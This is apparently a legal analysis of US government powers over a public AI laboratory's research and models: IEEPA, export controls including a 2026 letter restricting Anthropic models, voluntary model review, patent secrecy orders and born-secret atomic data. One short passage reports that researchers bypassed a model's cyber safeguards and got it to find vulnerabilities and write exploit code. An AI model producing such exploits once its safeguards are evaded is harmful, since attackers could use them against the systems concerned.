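IEEPA does not let a president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Lawyers call this exemption the Berman amendment, after Howard Berman, the congressman who promoted it. Congress passed it in 1988 after federal officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). In 1994 Congress added CD-ROMs and other new media to the list of examples and made the exemption apply regardless of format or medium of transmission.

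In 2020 the exemption stopped Trump from banning TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. His August order led the Commerce Department to prohibit five kinds of transactions involving the app, including distributing it through app stores and hosting its data. More than 100 million Americans used TikTok. The government argued that it was restricting only deals between businesses, not users.

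Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument on September 27, hours before the app-store ban was due to start. In this first ruling, he found that the purpose and effect of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users to zero, and that the government was therefore restricting, at least indirectly, the videos, photographs and news that people exchanged on the app. Nichols distinguished an older case in which a dealer in Cuban posters had challenged limits on travel to Cuba. The appeals court had sided with the government because travel was only loosely connected to importing posters.

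A month later, in a suit by TikTok users, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked all five prohibitions. ASIL Insights (2021), an international law series, quotes her faulting the government for ignoring "Congress's deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly'". On December 7, Nichols blocked the four prohibitions he had not already blocked.

Users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that Trump tried to ban at the same time, also won an early ruling, but mainly under the First Amendment. In September 2020, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco found that their First Amendment claim raised serious questions, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app.

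All of these were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court decided the issue before Biden revoked both bans in 2021. Congress later passed a law to force a sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The exemption limits what a president can do under IEEPA, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing another statute.

### Whether model weights are information

The exemption would protect the Laboratory's research papers. Nichols's reasoning might also protect a website where scientists in many countries exchanged those papers, even if the president's order targeted the company hosting the site. Whether the exemption covers model weights is less certain, and no court appears to have decided the question.

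Published weights have a good claim to the exemption because they are a file of numbers that anyone can download, and the exemption applies to any format and has an open-ended list of examples. The government would argue that weights are more like a machine than a publication. The statute's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, while people download weights to run them.

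In the nearest precedent on software, *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. The court accepted the Treasury Department's rule that the exemption for informational materials covers only material that already exists in finished form when the parties make their deal. Under that rule, weights that the Laboratory had already posted online would have a stronger claim to the exemption than a model it was adapting for a foreign partner. Answers that a hosted model generates for overseas users would have the weakest claim, because they do not exist until a user asks for them.

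The exemption also leaves out exports that the government already controls for national security reasons under an older export law. Congress repealed most of that law in 2018, but the United States Code still refers to the repealed sections, so a court would have to decide whether the exclusion now covers exports controlled under the replacement law. If it does, the Commerce Department could get around the exemption by putting weights on its control list first. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that listed some weights, though not published ones, but the Trump administration then stopped enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

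Published weights therefore probably qualify, but hosted models probably do not. Publishing a model would also give the Laboratory a practical advantage, because an order to stop exporting the model would not bring back copies already on computers around the world.

### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In 2025, Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs, which gave courts a reason to look closely at the Act's list of powers. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then put tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. The question in *Learning Resources v. Trump* was whether the power to "regulate" imports includes the power to tax them.

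On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that it does not, so a president cannot use IEEPA to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for all six justices in the majority on this point, observed that when Congress gives a president power over tariffs, it says so expressly and sets limits, such as a maximum rate or a time limit. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also lets a president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

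Three justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Writing for them, Roberts rejected the government's arguments that the doctrine has an exception for emergency laws and that it does not apply because tariffs affect foreign policy. The others in the majority, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He read "regulate" broadly enough to include tariffs and would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute like this one. Thomas also wrote his own dissent.

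Lawyers defending the Laboratory against an IEEPA order would therefore do better to argue from the statute's text, because that argument could keep all six votes.

The ruling ended the use of IEEPA to impose tariffs but left its ordinary uses in place, including asset freezes, trade bans and limits on foreign technology. The Court's official summary describes the listed powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description would help the Laboratory fight an order conscripting its American staff, but not an order cutting off its French partner.

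### Export controls without an emergency

A president can restrict much of the same activity without declaring an emergency, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. For most of 2001 to 2018, the government ran these controls under IEEPA because Congress had let the previous export law expire. The 2018 Act gave them a permanent basis. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it has little chance of winning just by showing that a decision was unreasonable.

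Export controls can apply to technology shared within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese national, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, but researchers on work or student visas usually do.

Commerce normally controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which it does not publish. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to particular customers in China. In August 2022, for example, it told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its best AI chips to China, and issued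 a general rule about six weeks later.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter to restrict AI models. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic had released two models on June 9 that shared the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organizations working on cyber defense could use it. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the same vulnerability, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce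 the same demonstration.

An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. The administration thus wanted to delay a domestic product launch as well as keep the models from foreign spies, and export law was the tool available.

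The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before the company could export either model, transfer it within another country or let any foreign national use it, wherever that person was. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that he had given no details of this concern.

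Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, because letting them use the models would be a deemed export. This is a severe restriction for an AI developer. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, estimates in *Under the Radar* that more than half the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals.

The order concerned foreigners, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But the order took effect at once, the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and any mistake might have been a crime. Anthropic therefore shut off both models that evening for everyone worldwide, including American customers.

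The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other organizations could use Mythos.

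Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but rejected harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to help government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of this extended existing work, and Anthropic may have wanted to do it anyway. But the promises went well beyond keeping the models from foreigners, and Anthropic made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its newest product.

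### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The law firm Mayer Brown identified several problems with using them here.

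The biggest legal question about export controls concerned remote access. Anthropic's customers send text to the model over the internet and get text back, without receiving a copy of the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using software on someone else's computer is not an export. Members of Congress had introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests they thought Commerce lacked the power. The deemed-export rule does not cover remote access either, because a foreign engineer who types questions into a model learns nothing about its weights or source code.

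The military intelligence regulation was also an awkward basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied equally to Canadian civilians and Chinese army officers. Mayer Brown called that scope unprecedented, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern.

Section 4817 also posed a difficulty because Congress designed it for technologies that agencies have identified together through a formal process that includes public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the Anthropic controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

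Anthropic would have had a strong case on these points, at least against the ban on remote access, but it complied and negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls while that suit was pending, so a judge may now find the case moot. The June letter therefore shut down a major AI model for almost three weeks without a court deciding whether the letter was legal, whereas the Pentagon dispute produced rulings on how far a supply-chain designation can go.

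### What a similar letter could do to the Laboratory

The president could tell the Laboratory's head to keep foreign nationals away from its models, unless the charter gave them a right of access. If the charter did, an is-informed letter to the private contractor that runs the site would be more useful. The contractor would face criminal penalties for disobeying the letter. It would have to bar its foreign staff from the models or separate them from their colleagues, which is difficult when a team shares code and computers.

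A letter to the developer whose model the Laboratory licenses would cause a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned after the June letter that foreign employees might be receiving an export even if they used a restricted model only through a company's internal tools or automated agents. The Laboratory's scientists would probably use such tools every day.

The regulations give civilian scientists some protection by excluding most published technology and software, as well as research results that scientists intend to publish. A charter that required the Laboratory to publish its work would make it easier to qualify for these exclusions. But the exclusions come mostly from regulations that Commerce can change, and the June letter suggests that officials in a hurry may act before settling whether an exclusion applies.

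An is-informed letter only requires a license, so it cannot make anyone do weapons work, but officials could offer the license in return for something else. If the government delayed the contractor's access to its own models, it could ask for early copies, computing time or staff for joint projects, much as Anthropic offered in June. The charter would forbid the Laboratory to accept military terms, but the contractor might have its own business to protect and no firewall covering the rest of its work.

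### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a gentler way to review new models. The order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

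Developers of such models can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of Trump's order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

Critics on both left and right argue that it became a licensing system anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto" approval regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar case. Its main evidence apart from Anthropic is that on June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief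 executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

Others take the disclaimer more seriously. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads section 3(c) as ruling out an approval agency for AI, but says the government's tests could later support one. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system under this order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns instead that a voluntary system will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out.

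The critics' account of that summer is the better one. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. The order's disclaimer in section 3(c) did not prevent this. It says only that the order itself does not create a licensing power, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Center for American Progress calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c), but Commerce claimed its power from the Export Control Reform Act.

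The evidence for a lasting system is thinner, since it comes mainly from two companies over a few weeks. The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but was still keeping it secret on October 13. That day Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what happens to a developer that declines to take part. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation can settle the rules for this administration and the next.

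Such a review would raise a problem for the Laboratory because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. It would put a new model in the hands of a military agency before anyone else outside the Laboratory had used it, though testing for dangerous abilities might be a sensible precaution and the Laboratory's scientists might welcome the help. On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models widely available to their own staff. If the charter barred military use without mentioning safety testing, the Laboratory's head would have to decide whether the NSA could have the model and what it could do with its copy after testing.

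## Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, once someone applies for a patent, a defense agency can have the Patent Office forbid the inventor to tell even other Americans about the invention. Export controls, by contrast, apply to the Laboratory's research only when it crosses a border or a foreign national sees it.

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, but only in wartime. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Congress passed the 1951 Act partly because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the temporary powers of the Second World War, and their expiry would have opened the secret files.

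### From application to order

Suppose the contractor that runs the Laboratory's site applies for a patent on a way to train models with far less computing power. The application has to explain the method well enough for a skilled person to repeat it, so it would also be useful to a foreign military. Patent Office staff screen every application, including the provisional ones that inventors file to secure an early filing date, against a list of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply.

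The current list is secret, so the contractor could not check in advance whether it includes AI training methods. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article (Nestor, 2026), describes the last readable version, from 1971. That version includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons.

If the government has no "property interest" in an invention, the Patent Office shows a sensitive application to the Defense Department and other designated defense agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, if the head of one of these agencies believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must order "that the invention be kept secret", and the agency does not have to prove the harm.

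If the government has a property interest in an invention, the statute lets the head of the "interested" agency decide whether to ask for a secrecy order, and that person needs to believe only that disclosure "might" be harmful. The House committee read this to mean that no other agency may ask for an order. On that reading, the Laboratory's head could keep the Pentagon from getting a secrecy order on an invention that the Laboratory owned.

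The Patent Office did not follow that reading. An assistant commissioner told the committee that if the NSA wanted to keep secret an invention that another agency had financed, his office might raise questions but would impose the order. The Laboratory might not own the invention anyway, since contractors usually keep the patents on federally funded work and give the government a license. The committee found that nobody had settled whether a license counts as a property interest.

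Few patent applications result in secrecy orders. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with security classification markings.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest allows wide use of the technical data but controls disclosures that would amount to an illegal export. Another puts classified data under the usual rules for classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases the other two do not. Examiners with security clearances continue to assess whether the invention qualifies for a patent, but the office will not issue one while the order lasts.

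Anyone who willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both, and the applicant can lose the patent and any claim to compensation. Withdrawing the application does not lift the order, because the Patent Office applies it to the invention itself. An American inventor also needs a license to file abroad within six months of filing at home, and the agency that requested the secrecy order can block that license.

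### How long an order lasts

A secrecy order lasts one year, and the Patent Office must renew it each time the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, orders last until a year after hostilities end. An order in effect or issued during a national emergency declared by the President lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

Read literally, the emergency clause applies today, because any national emergency in force triggers it, even one unrelated to the invention. But the Patent Office mentions only the one-year term in its 2025 notice. It was also renewing orders annually in 1980, when the Iran emergency was in effect.

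The best explanation is probably that the National Emergencies Act bars officials from using an emergency power until the president names the provision. A government lawyer could reply that the clause in section 181 gives officials no power to use and only lengthens orders they have already made. The Patent Office's practice is better evidence of how the law works now, but a president who wanted the longer term could remove most of the doubt by naming section 181 in a new order under an existing emergency.

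A national emergency would spare agencies the yearly decision on whether to renew secrecy orders, and having to make that decision seems to make some difference. Truman's 1950 emergency kept the orders in force without review until March 1979. When agencies then had to justify them, they renewed about 3,300, compared with roughly 4,100 in force at the start of 1978.

### Appeals and compensation

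The contractor could petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards such petitions to the defense agency for a decision. If the agency refused, the contractor could appeal to the Commerce Secretary. The House committee learned that only three appeals had reached the Secretary since 1958, and that the Patent Office had lifted each order before a ruling. The office now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit some disclosure.

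The Act also provides compensation for damage caused by secrecy and for any government use of the invention. An applicant can claim once the Patent Office has found the invention patentable, and the claim goes first to the agency that requested the order. If they cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. The Act gives no right to sue to anyone who made the invention as a full-time federal employee, which would rule out the Laboratory's own civil servants.

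Few inventors had collected compensation by 1980. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. It had settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued, and denied ten. Defense agencies maintained that an order caused no damage if the government was the only likely customer and had not used the invention. The contractor could name commercial AI companies as possible customers, but it would still have to put a price on a method it had never been allowed to sell.

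### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, published Patent Office figures for 2017 and 2018, and Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* extends the series to September 2024. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders on private inventors whose work the government has no stake in. The 2025 figures are less reliable because they come from Hansen's *Your patent sucks* (2026), a patent attorney's video that gives no source for them.

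| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | Orders lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | not given | not given | 18 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them, and none applied to a private inventor, so the rise came from inventions by the government and its contractors.

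No secrecy order is publicly known to concern AI, but the figures sort orders by sponsor and type rather than by technology, so an order on AI could not be identified from them. Some orders probably involve AI, because so many cover recent military inventions.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

The best-known secrecy orders went to people who had invented ways to keep communications private. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, used a National Science Foundation grant to design a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order, issued at the NSA's request. The order did not explain how the device threatened national security or how to appeal.

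Davida could hardly have complied fully with the order. He told the House committee that several students waiting in his office overheard the phone call in which he learned of it. He was also supposed to name the people who had received his technical report from him, but his department might already have sent copies to anyone who asked. The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation for help, and newspapers across the country covered the story. In June the Patent Office lifted the order in a one-paragraph document.

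At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, the inventors of the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted that order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in 1980.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later blamed "inadequate Government attention" to how officials applied the law. He described the Davida order as a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that research had already passed, and said his staff had disagreed about the scrambler. The agency then began requiring a board of senior employees to approve each request for an order.

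Publicity got the secrecy orders on both inventions lifted within months. A Laboratory scientist with a university post and press contacts might get an order lifted the same way, but the contractor would have more reason to stay quiet if it depended on other federal contracts.

### What the House committee concluded

In its December 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations found that invention secrecy had continued from wartime "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". It thought the system put private inventors at an unfair disadvantage and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The Defense Department had also delegated its authority so far down the ranks that the committee doubted anyone in the Secretary's office understood the law.

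The committee asked Congress to reconsider the Act. It suggested requiring stronger evidence of harm than an official's opinion, letting the Commissioner refuse a request, and making agency heads either request orders personally or submit them to review. Congress has not changed the core of section 181. An agency head's opinion is still enough to require a secrecy order, and the Commissioner still has to issue it.

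### The First Amendment objection

A secrecy order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court said there is a heavy presumption against such bans and let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor argues that if the government could not suppress secrets taken from its own files, it should have an even harder time suppressing an idea a private inventor developed independently. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, so she thinks challenging individual orders is more promising than challenging the whole Act.

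Justice Department lawyers had taken a similar view of the related arms export rules in May 1978, advising the White House that they were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought a system of review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Secrecy orders have few safeguards, and no judge has to approve them.

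In 1980 the department would not tell the House committee whether the Invention Secrecy Act was constitutional, but its witness argued that a properly drafted criminal statute may forbid private people to disclose defense information when the danger is serious enough. Inman said that if Davida had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". This suggests that inventors accept the risk of a secrecy order when they seek a patent. But that would better justify withholding the patent than threatening an inventor with prison for publishing a paper.

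In court, the government has been able to avoid the constitutional question. In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defense against heat-seeking missiles sued after the Patent Office had lifted their secrecy order. The judge agreed with the Air Force that they had no standing to seek a ruling because any restriction on their speech was in the past. If an inventor sues while an order is still in force, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out or end the case.

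A private inventor has a strong First Amendment objection to a secrecy order, though it is hard to get a court to hear it. The Laboratory's own objection would be much weaker, because a federal agency has no obvious First Amendment right against the government's decision to keep a government invention secret. The contractor and its researchers would be better placed to sue.

### How the Laboratory could avoid an order

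A secrecy order requires a patent application, so the Laboratory could avoid one by not filing. It would have little reason to patent model weights, and it could keep a training method as a trade secret or publish it in a paper. American law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply for a patent, though publishing first can forfeit their rights in countries with stricter rules. Section 181 has no explicit exemption for published inventions, but an order would achieve little once other researchers had the paper.

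The greater danger is an early filing that nobody at the Laboratory thinks much about. If the contractor's patent lawyers filed a provisional application a month before a paper was due, a secrecy order could stop the paper even if the charter required the Laboratory to publish its research. Colleagues who already knew the method would also have to keep it secret.

A secrecy order cannot make anyone in the program work for the military. The government could still use the invention while keeping it from civilian companies, subject to the compensation rules, and it has a separate power to use patents without the owner's permission. If the research produced nuclear weapons information, that information would be secret as Restricted Data even if no one applied for a patent.

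## Atomic information that is secret from its creation

The Laboratory could avoid a secrecy order by never applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act is harder to avoid because it makes some nuclear information secret from the moment it exists, before any official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

The Act's own term is Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all data on three subjects:

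- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The first subject is broad because the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines the "design" of a weapon to include the research data behind the drawings as well as the drawings themselves. The other two subjects cover much of civilian nuclear power, so a program could produce Restricted Data without working on weapons.

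### How ordinary secrets differ

Most government secrets are classified under a separate system, which presidents run by executive order. Information becomes secret in that system only when an authorized official decides it meets the order's test, and the system generally covers only information the government owns or controls. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified material unless the government first acquired rights in it.

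Information can be Restricted Data even if no official has decided to classify it and the government does not own it. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that officials can declassify Restricted Data but have no power to make information Restricted Data. A nuclear weapon design created at the Laboratory would be secret from the start, even if the Laboratory's head did not know about it. A president who wanted to hide the Laboratory's ordinary research, by contrast, would need an official to make a classification decision, which would leave a record.

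### From the Manhattan Project to private research

Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the idea that atomic information is secret from its creation in a study printed with the House committee's 1980 report. He began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, where everything was secret, including the project's existence.

Physicists had begun keeping secrets even earlier, in 1940, when American scientists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One of those papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which, as Quist notes, they could never get in sufficient quantity. But in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading names in the field had disappeared from American and British journals, and wrote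 to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and would have restricted only related technical information. His committee could not find a workable line between the two. Early in 1946, news of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada also made its members more cautious. By April they had renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and added the category of Restricted Data to it. Many in the House still thought the bill too lax, and it survived one motion to send it back to committee by only nine votes.

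The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in January 1947 and inherited hundreds of thousands of secret documents. Its lawyers soon asked whether the Act also covered people outside the government program, since theYords "all data" applied no matter who produced the data. The Attorney General replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He also suggested that Congress could remove any doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

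The question mattered little while the Commission controlled nearly all the research through contracts. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private industry and let companies see some Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. The Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data but made declassification easier. Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not "adversely" affect defense and security. Since 1954, they have had to release whatever they judge publishable without "undue risk".

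Critics wanted Congress to go further. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, proposed that atomic data be "born free" except for specific categories such as weapons. An outside panel made a similar recommendation in 1956. The Commission defended the "born secret" rules as a form of civilian control, objecting that the change would let the military decide whether reactor technology with military uses stayed secret.

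Private research became a serious problem in 1960, when American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium and could fit into small plants that are easy to hide. Over the next few years the Commission's staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, to require permits for sharing privately produced Restricted Data. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act authorized it, because he thought Congress would have been explicit about such a drastic step. The New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for limiting private people's rights and thought the regulation was unconstitutional. A redraft in January 1969 still did not convince the commissioners, and the regulation never took effect. They went back to negotiating secrecy contracts with companies that involved no payment.

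The born secret doctrine is weaker in law than its reputation suggests. The words "all data" support it, and officials have relied on it since the 1940s, but some government lawyers doubted that it applied to private people.

In 1998 the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, began requiring its Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing before it classified privately produced information as Restricted Data. According to Quist, the first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes. The rule is a useful safeguard, but it fits awkwardly with the doctrine, because information that is secret from its creation should not need a decision to make it secret.

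### Access, release and punishment

People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data. The clearance follows a background investigation. A Q clearance allows full access, while an L clearance allows more limited access.

Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Department may also let Defense Department employees, contractors and members of the armed forces see data they need for their duties, once the Defense Department has vetted them. Sharing the data with another country requires a formal agreement, and agreements on civilian cooperation cannot cover weapon design.

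The Energy Department decides what to declassify. For data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which despite its name is still secret. Since 2013 they have been able to move weapon design information back.

Under the department's 1998 rules, officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need. Quist is unsure that the Act gives them that much discretion.

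The Act punishes people for passing on Restricted Data but not for having it. Energy Department witnesses told the House committee in 1980 that private citizens could possess it and did not have to submit their work for review. However, anyone who invents something useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must apply for a patent or report the invention to the department.

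Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help another country can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if they only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way. Government scientists can also be fined for knowingly giving someone information without authorization if they had reason to believe it was Restricted Data, regardless of how they expected it to be used. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as the Justice Department did in 1979.

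### *United States v. The Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on assignment for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, found out how a hydrogen bomb works by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees and reading published sources. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", was meant to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

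On February 27, 1979, the Energy Department received a copy of the article to check for technical accuracy. Its reviewers found Restricted Data in the article and asked the magazine to cut or rewrite the relevant passages. The editors refused. On March 9 the Justice Department obtained a temporary order against publication from Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin.

The government did not accuse Morland of using classified documents. It argued that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same facts. It also argued that the Act was too broad because it covered "all data" and too vague because ordinary people could not know what officials had declassified.

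Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, ruled for the government on March 26 after reading many expert statements. In one, the physicist Hans Bethe said that *The Progressive*'s article described the essential design of the hydrogen bomb and that he did not believe outside scientists knew it. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission had asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of Bethe's own article on the bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

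Warren concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, observing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. To show how a simple idea can elude experts, he described French physicists in the 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of an equation. Nobody caught the omission for about a year.

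Warren considered the Pentagon Papers case different because its documents were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had suggested that a government might stop newspapers from publishing troop movements in wartime. Warren thought the technical details of a hydrogen bomb were comparable to troop movements.

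The judge's main argument was that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

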